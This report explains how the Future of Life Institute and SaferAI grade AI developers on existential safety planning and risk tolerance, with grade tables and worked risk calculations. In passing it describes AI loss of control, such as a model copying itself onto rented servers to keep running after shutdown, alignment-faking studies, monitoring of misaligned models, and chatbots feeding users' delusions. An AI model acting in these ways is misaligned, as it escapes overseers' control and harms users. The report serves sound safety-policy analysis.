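# Why every AI developer gets low grades for existential safety planning

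## Who grades AI developers, and what the grades say

Outside raters grade AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, on how well they prepare for disasters their models could cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades existential safety, meaning preparedness for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, on a scale from A+ to F. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+. Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all got an F.

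A separate group of researchers, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, did a narrower assessment, scoring the written safety policies of twelve developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that none reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a developer says it will accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%. Only five developers appear in both assessments (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), so together the two cover sixteen companies.

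Both findings apply to particular editions. The top existential safety grade in December 2025 was a D, according to The Independent, so it has since risen by a third of a grade. Risk tolerance scores have changed much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a July score sheet based on SaferAI's criteria, gave xAI 57% for setting a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues scored a later version of xAI's policy and gave it 13%.

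### The basic terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as a small group using an AI model to make and release a biological weapon. Developers set different thresholds for such harm. In the definitions that Stelling and colleagues collected, OpenAI counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI's misuse policy sets a threshold of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

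An existential risk threatens humanity with extinction or with a permanent loss of people's ability to decide their own future. An engineered pandemic that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself onto rented servers, earn the money to pay for them, and keep running after its developer has switched off the original. Some developers already test for the abilities this would take, which they call autonomous replication. Loss of control need not be existential, since people might regain control of a weak system within days. More capable systems are more worrying, so discussions of loss of control often turn to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every kind of intellectual work. One example would be a system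 that did AI research better than every human researcher and could design its own successors faster than people could check them.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risk. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most frameworks use "if-then" rules, which require the company to strengthen its protections if a model reaches a set capability threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, for example, Anthropic set a threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction.

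Such rules should be based on a risk tolerance, which in its full form combines a severity with a probability. For example, a developer might state (the numbers are invented) that it accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an event killing 1,000 people. Multiplying the two gives an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year from events of that size, which outsiders could compare with what society accepts from dams or airlines. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a severity, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of that harm OpenAI would accept.

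Every developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk. If it does not write that level down, outsiders have to infer it from the safeguards the developer chose, and they have no fixed baseline for detecting a later weakening.

### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023 and gives a short history in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first developer to adopt such a policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023, and the company describes the policy as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own.

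In May 2024 the practice spread well beyond those three. At the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to write and publish such policies. That autumn, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted another thirteen companies that intended to publish by February 2025. Four more companies later joined the pledge. By December 2025 twelve had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Stelling and colleagues scored these twelve. Several signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), published nothing. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

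METR compared the twelve documents and found that all of them describe measures against misuse of a deployed model and some form of accountability. Eleven cover the protection of model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. The more demanding commitments are less common. Nine of the twelve contain conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting its development.

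Each developer wrote its own framework without needing outside approval, and can rewrite it. Revisions are frequent. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework.

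### The three raters

Once developers had put their plans in writing, outsiders could grade them. In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed seven criteria and a scale from A to F, and left the grading to others. Three raters have since graded developers repeatedly or in depth.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. Its first index, published in November 2024, covered six AI developers. The July 2026 edition is the fourth and covers nine. The institute's staff gather evidence on each company from published documents, news reports and a questionnaire. A panel of seven outside experts then uses this evidence to set the grades. One of the panelists is Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. The panel grades each company in six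 domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

FLI says openly that it wants the grades to put pressure on companies, and it has strong views of its own. Axios quoted FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, who does not sit on the panel, as saying of the July results that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

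SaferAI is a smaller and more specialised organisation, which Semafor describes in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) as a France-based nonprofit concerned with risk management. Its researchers assess developers almost entirely on their safety frameworks. They compare each framework with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and give it a percentage score on each of 65 criteria. A score of 0% means the developer does not mention the matter, and 100% means its treatment could hardly be better.

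AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, and went online on 30 April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and without ties to any organisation. Stein-Perlman listed actions that developers could take to make AI safer, then checked which developers had taken them. A rebuilt version followed in May 2025. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) said "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site as mostly a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed real information and were better than any alternative then available. The site was last updated in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect anything developers did in 2026.

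### Absolute grades and relative rankings

Another commenter under the same post asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question applies to any of these raters, and the answer depends on whether a grade compares a developer with a fixed standard or with other developers.

In a hypothetical class, three pupils sit an arithmetic exam with a pass mark of 60 out of 100. Ana scores 38, Ben 25 and Chloe 10. Ana ranks first, and a teacher who graded purely by rank would give her an A. An absolute grade compares each pupil with the pass mark, so all three fail. Next term Ben improves to 45 while the others' scores stay the same. Ben now ranks first, but all three still fail. If all three had instead gained 30 points, the ranking would not have changed, but Ana would have passed.

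FLI's panel gives absolute grades. The grading sheets set out what each letter requires, regardless of a company's size or home country, so all nine companies could get an A or all nine an F. News coverage tends to lead with the companies' ranking, which can change while their existential safety grades stay the same. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall between December 2025 and July 2026, but its existential safety grade was an F in both editions. Even first place does not mean a high grade, since Anthropic leads the overall table with a C+ and shares the lead on existential safety with a D+.

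Rankings also differ because the raters assess different things. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21% to 20% overall) because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on some matters and Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, which also counts things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. These scores don't settle which company is more careful, but both raters put both companies far below full marks.

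However, we learn little about individual developers from an absolute grade if the standard is too hard for any of them to meet. Stelling and colleagues partly concede this. They call their criteria "an aspirational benchmark", borrowed from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and they allow that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The defence is that the standard should depend on the size of the possible harm, and that regulators and the public may reasonably expect the kind of assurance from AI developers that they get from operators of nuclear plants. That seems right for deciding how much assurance is enough, but it helps less in deciding how much to blame a developer for falling short, because a company can fail for lack of effort or because nobody yet knows how to meet the standard.

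### What a grade measures

The grades are based on published plans and practices and do not measure the probability of a disaster. The danger from an AI developer also depends on how capable its models are, how they behave, and what safeguards it has but hasn't made public. When FLI chose the companies for its July index, for example, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, and FLI kept it in the index partly because of its continued investment. A developer in that position may have no plan and still pose less danger today than a leading developer with a partial plan.

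Raters assess plans because there is no accident record for the worst outcomes. Aviation became safe largely because people investigated crashes and changed the rules afterwards. Some AI harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, might leave no chance to learn from a first failure.

This leaves the raters dependent on what developers choose to disclose. Five of the nine companies in the July index answered FLI's questionnaire. The institute acknowledges that it has to take official reports as truthful, and that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that reveals little about them. The problem is worse for SaferAI's researchers because they score only the framework, so a developer with careful practices but a thin framework will score lower than it deserves. Scores can also be too high. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation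 results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

A developer may keep a promise that is itself inadequate. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a process, but they don't test whether the process would work. A developer could get marks for having a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach it.

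## How the Future of Life Institute grades existential safety

OpenAI has received a different existential safety grade in each of the index's four editions: a D-, an F, a D and, in July 2026, a D+. The D+ is an average of the grades that individual panel members gave the company.

### What the panel reads

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent it to the panel the same day. Besides the companies' own publications, they used interviews with company leaders, testimony to governments and press reports, which sometimes reveal practices that a company has not disclosed. To fill the gaps, they emailed each company a 35-question survey on 20 April. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. xAI did not, though it had answered for earlier editions.

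Because of the closing date, the panel graded documents that were slightly out of date when the results came out. The grading sheets cite version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but version 3.4 was in force a day after Axios reported the results.

FLI sorts the evidence on existential safety under four indicators: strategy, internal monitoring, technical research, and support for outside researchers.

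The strategy indicator is the most demanding. FLI assumes that these companies are trying to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and that many expect to succeed within two to five years. Ideally, such a company should have a detailed research plan that is highly likely to solve control and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) very soon. It should also be able to show that it would notice a misaligned system and reliably stop it from escaping human control, and it should have decided in advance how to respond to serious warning signs.

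FLI also wants a plan for the period in which AI overtakes people in critical fields. The company should state clear criteria for halting development or deployment. It should have a concrete roadmap for cyber-defences that can keep out terrorist groups and well-funded states, and those defences should be ready before it develops critically dangerous systems. For the time after AI has overtaken people, the company should explain how it would govern superhuman AI or let society control it, how it would stop its own insiders from using the AI to seize political power, and how people would share the benefits if AI put huge numbers of them out of work.

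No company could meet that last demand without governments. But FLI excludes documents that mainly make recommendations to governments and other outsiders, so a developer gets no credit under this indicator for arguing that governments should meet it.

The staff found no explicit strategy at OpenAI for ensuring control or alignment of AGI, although they noted that the company regularly updates its research and planning. They reached the same finding for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A separate column shows whether each company has a quantitative safety plan, which FLI defines as numerical bounds on the risk that alignment or control fails. The staff found no public plan of this kind at any of the nine companies.

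The monitoring indicator concerns models that a company uses internally, often before it releases them. FLI gives credit for concrete plans to detect and stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions, especially plans that take effect at a stated level of capability. General statements are not enough, nor is monitoring research that the company has no stated plan to apply. The staff found a public plan at OpenAI and some relevant commitments at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai described its measures only in the survey. The staff found nothing at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

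Extending AI Lab Watch's count, FLI tallied the relevant technical research each company published between 2023 and the end of May 2026. Anthropic published 46 pieces, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba Cloud four. FLI found none from the other four companies. The count gives minor and major papers equal weight, so it is only a rough guide to effort.

AI developers can support outside researchers with mentoring, money, or deeper access to models than ordinary customers get. OpenAI provides mentors for a training programme in AI safety research and offers outside researchers up to $1,000 in model credits. In February 2026 it also committed $7.5 million to an alignment research fund that the UK AI Security Institute had created. DeepSeek, Mistral and others publish their model weights, which FLI counts as deep access because outsiders can study the models directly.

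### What each letter requires

FLI gives the reviewers a short description of each grade. In paraphrase:

- A: a comprehensive strategy that rests on evidence, with quantitative safeguards and research plans for alignment and for preventing loss of control
- B: a strong strategy with clear aims and technical methods that are likely to prevent catastrophe
- C: a basic strategy with general preparation and some research, but few technical or measurable safeguards
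- D: a weak strategy, with vague or incomplete plans and little sign of technical rigour
- F: no credible strategy, with no safeguards or with conduct that adds to catastrophic risk

An A requires numbers because a company can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable without them. A company with good researchers and several layers of safeguards may still not know whether its chance of losing control is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 report, one reviewer wrote that AGI developers must show that "risks are actually below an acceptable threshold", but that none had a plan for doing so.

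When the Future of Life Institute released the first edition, Stuart Russell commented on its website that no current safety work provided a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that such guarantees did not seem possible for giant opaque models trained on vast amounts of data. If Russell is right, no developer that builds AI this way can earn an A.

To get a C, a company needs only a basic strategy. It does not need to have solved alignment or quantified its risk. The Future of Life Institute's advice to the companies has been correspondingly modest. On its web page for the July 2025 edition, FLI urged all of them to publish "a first concrete plan, however imperfect" for controlling the systems they hoped to build. In its December 2025 report, FLI added that they could instead make clear that they did not intend to build such systems.

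The scale leaves a lot to reviewers' judgment because it is mostly about strategy, while three of the four indicators cover other things. A reviewer who read that OpenAI had no explicit strategy could justify an F, while one who gave more weight to its monitoring and its 28 publications could justify a C-. An F also covers companies that make a catastrophe more likely, so a reviewer who thought OpenAI was racing recklessly could fail it despite its research.

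### From several opinions to one letter

Seven people sat on the July 2026 panel. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj are university researchers who work on safe or responsible AI. Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI chose them for their expertise and because they had no conflicts of interest involving the companies, but an organisation less worried about AI might have chosen a panel that graded less harshly.

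Reviewers grade only the domains that fit their expertise. Those who grade existential safety give each company a single letter for the whole domain and may add a brief justification. FLI sets no fixed weights for the four indicators, so one reviewer can base the grade mostly on strategy and another mostly on research. FLI converts the letters into numbers using the American grade-point system, in which an A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. A company's score for the domain is the average of the reviewers' numbers, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

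FLI keeps the individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, but this means readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. If three reviewers each gave OpenAI a D+, the average would be 1.3, which is a D+. If they instead gave it a C+, a C- and an F, the average would be 1.33, also a D+. In the second case, one reviewer would think OpenAI has somewhat more than a basic strategy, while another would think it has no credible strategy.

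We also don't know how many people graded existential safety in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers per domain for the December 2025 edition, but its July 2026 account of the method mentions no minimum. The numerical domain scores in its July 2025 report are a clue. xAI scored 0.23 on existential safety, the average of one D- and two Fs. All seven scores in the domain are consistent with three reviewers or with that report's full panel of six, but not with four or five.

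### Where one grade ends and the next begins

FLI publishes the number that each letter stands for, but it does not explain how it turns an average back into a letter. It seems to round down, so a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's full value. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and its overall grade fell from a C+ (2.3) to a C (2.0), even though 2.28 is closer to a C+. Every overall score in the four editions fits this rule. Alibaba Cloud, for example, scored 0.98 in December 2025 and got a D-, not a D.

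OpenAI scored 0.67 for existential safety in July 2025, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-, and its grade was rounded down to an F. Google DeepMind scored 0.77 and got a D-. OpenAI would have got a D- too if a single reviewer had graded it one step higher. The Future of Life Institute attributed the F to a worsening safety culture at OpenAI, and one reviewer wrote that the company had lost most of its safety researchers. That may well explain OpenAI's low score, but the gap of 0.1 between the two companies is smaller than a pass and a fail suggest.

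For July 2026, FLI published only letter grades for each domain. If it followed the same rule, OpenAI's D+ means an average of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7, and an F means an average below 0.7. The six companies with an F may therefore have had quite different scores. In July 2025, Meta's F was a 0.33 and DeepSeek's was a zero, so at least one reviewer graded Meta above an F, while no reviewer did so for DeepSeek.

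### The grades since 2024

The scorecard in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* is dated 11 December 2024, but FLI's website lists the edition under November. FLI has published three more editions since.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
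| Meta | F | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F |
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators in the whole index | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Panel members | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

FLI has issued 30 existential safety grades. Nineteen are Fs, and none is higher than a D+. The top grade rose from a D to a D+ in July 2026, but that only returned it to its level in the first edition. Of the six companies FLI has graded from the start, only OpenAI has a better grade now than in December 2024.

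A company can improve its planning and still get the same grade. FLI holds that a company's strategy should become more sophisticated as its ambitions grow and its expected date for AGI gets closer. By that standard, the same plan deserves a lower grade in 2026 than in 2024, and a company has to keep improving to stay at a D. The published letter grades don't show how strictly each reviewer applies this standard.

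Changes in the index also make the editions harder to compare. The number of indicators fell from 42 to 33 after the first edition, when the domain was called "Existential Safety Strategy". The domain has had the same four indicators since July 2025, and FLI's later additions all concern other domains. Changes to the panel are a bigger problem. Only Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have served on all four panels. Yoshua Bengio left after the first edition for lack of time. Li and Zeng joined for December 2025, and Trager joined for July 2026, by which time Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left. If only a few people grade each domain, one replacement could move a company's grade by one step on the letter scale. OpenAI's rise from a D to a D+ is therefore weak evidence of a real change. The absence of any grade above D+ is much more reliable evidence, because it has held through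 every change of panel.

The July 2026 report is also inconsistent about its results. The Future of Life Institute writes in both the summary and the results chapter that no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, so a reader would assume that at least one company got a C-. But the tables in both places, and the section on existential safety, show no grade above a D+. The report also gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in the tables and a C+ in the text, and in one place it refers to its nine companies as "the eight companies". These last two errors look like leftovers from the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies and gave OpenAI a C+. It is safer to rely on the tables, because their grades agree with one another and their overall grades match the published scores.

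### Why the panel graded so low

The panel's main complaint has hardly changed since the first edition, when it judged every company's strategy inadequate for keeping human-level AI safe and under control. In July 2026 it found that even OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". According to the Future of Life Institute, these three scored higher than the rest only because they did more research and gave more support to outside researchers. OpenAI's D+ therefore mostly reflects work that might eventually contribute to a plan.

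The amount of research does not determine the grade either. In July 2026, Google DeepMind got a lower grade than OpenAI despite having 40 publications to OpenAI's 28. Some reviewers value particular lines of work. In July 2025, one praised Anthropic's studies of models that pretend to share their developers' goals, and thought the studies made the company's commitment to detecting misalignment more credible.

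Several reviewers criticised the pace of development at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described both companies as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and warned that people could permanently lose control of AI. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Reviewers gave Meta some credit for starting to engage with such risks. They found little engagement with existential safety or little credible strategy at xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies.

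One reviewer objected to companies relying mainly on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". The reviewer added that interpretability would at best catch most problems, and that it doesn't account for the setting in which people use the model. The reviewer is right that detection alone doesn't prevent harm, but it can still help, as a smoke alarm does, if the company responds well to a bad result. FLI already covers this in its strategy indicator, where it asks companies for protocols on warning signs.

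A reviewer also argued that alignment is inadequate as a main strategy, because some of the worst harms so far come from models that comply too readily. The reviewer cited chatbots that feed a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts and models that help with cyberattacks. This argument is less convincing, because a chatbot that encourages suicide is doing something no developer intends and is therefore badly aligned by the usual definition. The argument works better against a narrow form of alignment that means obeying or pleasing the user.

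A reviewer also said that reading a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, is an untrustworthy way to check what the model is doing. The reviewer complained that companies present the technique as showing how the model really thinks. FLI does not name the reviewers who made these remarks, so we cannot tell how widely the panel agreed with them or how much they affected the grades.

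### The limits FLI admits

FLI acknowledges several weaknesses in its method besides its dependence on what companies choose to disclose. It cannot judge how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, because companies rarely publish this. Because it focuses on documents, it may undervalue safety culture, which matters a great deal but is hard to measure. It also accepts that the reviewers' backgrounds shape their grades, and that letting them choose their own weightings makes the grading less consistent.

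In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described its method as "rather Western-centric". Companies score higher on the index for regulating themselves and publishing the results, and FLI noted that both are less common in China, where the state already regulates generative AI. Since December 2025 it has given reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain. On existential safety, FLI found no binding law, local rule or technical standard, only speeches and policy documents about keeping AI under human control. The summary therefore gives reviewers little reason to raise a Chinese company's grade. In July 2026 the panel described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

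It is hard to tell from a grade like Z.ai's F whether a company has no plan or an unpublished one. Z.ai told FLI in the survey that it has an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk. The reviewers could not read it, and the indicator covers only published plans, so Z.ai would have got no credit for the strategy however good it was.

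## How SaferAI scores risk tolerance

Like FLI, SaferAI's researchers give no credit for unpublished plans. To score risk tolerance, they ask how much harm a developer would accept, at what probability, and how it intends to stay below that level.

Stelling and colleagues based their 65 criteria on the four-part process in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), an earlier paper by Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues. The process, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, consists of identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating (reducing) them, and governing the whole process. Risk tolerance belongs to risk analysis and evaluation. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, and Malcolm Murray worked on both the earlier paper and the study of twelve frameworks.

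### From a risk tolerance to a pause

SaferAI expects a developer to work through five steps:

1. It states a risk tolerance, ideally with a number for both severity and probability. One example from the study is a chance below 1% per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.
2. It builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how its AI could lead to that harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe each scenario is.
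3. It chooses a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, and sets a threshold for it. The indicator is usually a score on a test of dangerous abilities.
4. It pairs that threshold with one for a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. A model that crosses the risk threshold needs safeguards that meet the control threshold.
5. If the safeguards fall short, it pauses development or deployment until they improve.

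The later steps depend on the risk tolerance. A developer can pick a test score at which it will add safeguards, but it can't show that the score is low enough unless it has decided how much risk it will accept.

The controls come in three kinds. Containment measures protect the model weights from theft. Deployment measures, such as filters and user monitoring, stop people from misusing a released model. Assurance processes provide evidence that the model itself won't cause harm even though it could, so they matter most for preventing loss of control. A developer needs a separate control threshold for each kind.

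### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Its risk modellers estimate that 20 people a year would seriously try to use the model for such an attack. They also use the model's score on a laboratory troubleshooting test to estimate how much it would raise each person's chance of success.

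At a score of 60%, the model would add an estimated 1 in 2 million to each person's chance. For 20 people, that adds up to 1 in 100,000, which equals the tolerance. The developer therefore sets its key risk indicator threshold at 60%. A model that scores lower needs no special safeguards against this risk.

The next model scores 80%, and the modellers estimate that it would add 1 in 2,000 to each person's chance. Without safeguards, the yearly risk would be 20 in 2,000, or 1 in 100. That is a thousand times the tolerance, so the key control indicator threshold is a safeguard failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 of these people.

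The developer now hires testers to attack the safeguards, and 1 in 200 attempts succeeds. If real attackers succeeded as often, the yearly risk would be 1 in 100 times 1 in 200, or 1 in 20,000. This is five times the tolerance, so the developer holds back the model and improves the safeguards. Even if every attack on the improved safeguards failed, the developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1 in 1,000.

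The calculation leaves out theft of the model weights. Someone who stole them could remove the safeguards, so the developer would also need a control threshold for security. The estimates may also be badly wrong. If 200 people tried instead of 20, the risk would be ten times what the developer believed. But an outsider who doubted the figure of 20 could replace it and redo the calculation, which is impossible when a developer only promises to avoid "severe" harm.

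Britain's nuclear regulator uses targets of this kind. For accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 or more people, its upper level is 1 in 100,000 per year, and its objective is 1 in 10 million per year. xAI's threshold for misuse also starts at about 100 deaths, but it has no probability attached, so nobody can compare it with the nuclear target. Nuclear engineers do have the advantage of decades of data about how pumps, valves and reactors fail.

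### How the researchers scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. Each score was 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 10% means that the developer barely acknowledges the matter, 25% that it gives a few details, 50% that it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% that only minor gaps remain. The steps are smaller at the bottom because the researchers wanted to separate a brief mention from no mention.

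Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". On some criteria, a developer can also get credit for work done by outsiders. For example, a developer that doesn't evaluate its models thoroughly itself can still get full marks by commissioning thorough evaluations from a third party.

One researcher scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between developers. The team published more than 100,000 words explaining the scores and suggesting improvements, far more than FLI's panel provides. But the two checkers reviewed existing scores, so we don't know how often two researchers scoring separately would have agreed.

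The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI had helped G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third overall but got 7% for risk tolerance, so any advantage did not extend to that score.

The table shows the overall scores and the parts that matter most here, all in percent. The last column covers assurance processes.

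| | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance | Loss-of-control measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 28 | 16 | 30 |
| G42 | 24 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | 21 | 27 | 22 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 21 | 4 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Amazon | 18 | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| xAI | 16 | 21 | 13 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Magic | 11 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
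| Naver | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Cohere | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Median | 18 | 17 | 7 | 6 |

Each of the four parts counts for a quarter of the overall score. Risk tolerance makes up 35% of one part, risk analysis and evaluation, so it counts for just under 9% of the total. Because this weight is small, Anthropic can lead the table with only 7% on risk tolerance. It got the highest scores for governance (49%) and risk treatment (41%).

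### The five criteria for risk tolerance

Three of the five criteria concern the tolerance itself. They have equal weight and together make up 80% of the risk tolerance score. The other two concern how the developer arrived at its tolerance and make up the remaining 20%.

Developers can earn marks most easily by stating the most harm they would accept from each kind of risk. Describing a scenario is enough. Meta got 75% because it lists the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each risk area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI got 50% because it gives a clear threshold for misuse but none for loss of control. OpenAI also got 50%. Anthropic got 25% because readers have to infer its tolerance from its capability thresholds.

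Google DeepMind scored only 10%. It links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define the phrase. Its score fell when it replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0. In version 2.0, it gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. In version 3.0, it refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also added a clause that lets it weigh a model's risk against the risk from competitors' models, which lowered its score because such a comparison sets no fixed limit.

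A developer can score higher by attaching a probability to each scenario. For example, it might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of large-scale fraud with its model. None of the twelve did this, but OpenAI, Magic and Meta each got 10%. OpenAI and Magic had at least defined severe harm partly in numbers. Meta had only said it hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. Meta's score seems generous, because hoping for better methods doesn't set a tolerance. xAI got 0% here despite its figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion, perhaps because they cover only misuse.

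The most demanding criterion requires numbers for both severity and probability in every risk area. All twelve developers scored 0% on it. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal tolerance as the product of the two numbers, but the product alone doesn't distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance of 1,000 deaths from a 1 in 100 chance of one death. Both give an expected toll of 0.01 deaths, and most people would want to know which one a developer had in mind. A developer should therefore publish both numbers, as the study's own example does.

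Developers earned almost no marks on the two criteria about process. Under the first, a developer gets marks for consulting the public or regulators about its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning that research and information from industry forums help it set its thresholds, and the other eleven developers got 0%. Under the second, a developer that accepts more risk than the nuclear or aviation industry gets marks for justifying the difference, for example with a cost-benefit analysis. All twelve got 0% on this criterion.

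Meta's top score of 22% comes from its 75%, 10% and 0% on the tolerance itself, which average about 28%, and 80% of that is about 22%. OpenAI had the same scores except for a 50% in place of the 75%. That one-step difference on one criterion, which reasonable scorers could disagree about, accounts for the whole gap between Meta's 22% and OpenAI's 16%.

A developer that described its risk tolerance perfectly in words, but gave no probability and explained no process, would get only 27%. No developer reached 25%, mostly because none of the twelve frameworks gives a probability. A slightly more lenient scorer might have put Meta above 25%, but the absence of probabilities doesn't depend on the scorer's judgment.

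A developer could also easily raise its score without making anyone safer. For example, xAI could add "with a probability below 1 in 100,000 per year" to its misuse threshold and earn marks on the two criteria where it now has none. This number would be useful only if xAI also published the risk model behind it.

### Thresholds without a tolerance

Developers did somewhat better on turning a tolerance into thresholds, where OpenAI got the highest score, 34%. Most developers describe dangerous abilities in words, and eight of the twelve got 10% or less for putting numbers on them. A common phrase is "meaningful uplift", which means that a model gives real help to someone planning an attack, but the phrase doesn't specify how much help is meaningful. OpenAI was more exact about AI that speeds up AI research. One of its thresholds is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time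 it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Thresholds for security were the most developed. G42 got 90% for describing which attackers its security should stop at each capability level. Google DeepMind got 75% for referring to a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that ranks security by the attackers it can withstand. OpenAI got 10% because it did not say how much security would be enough.

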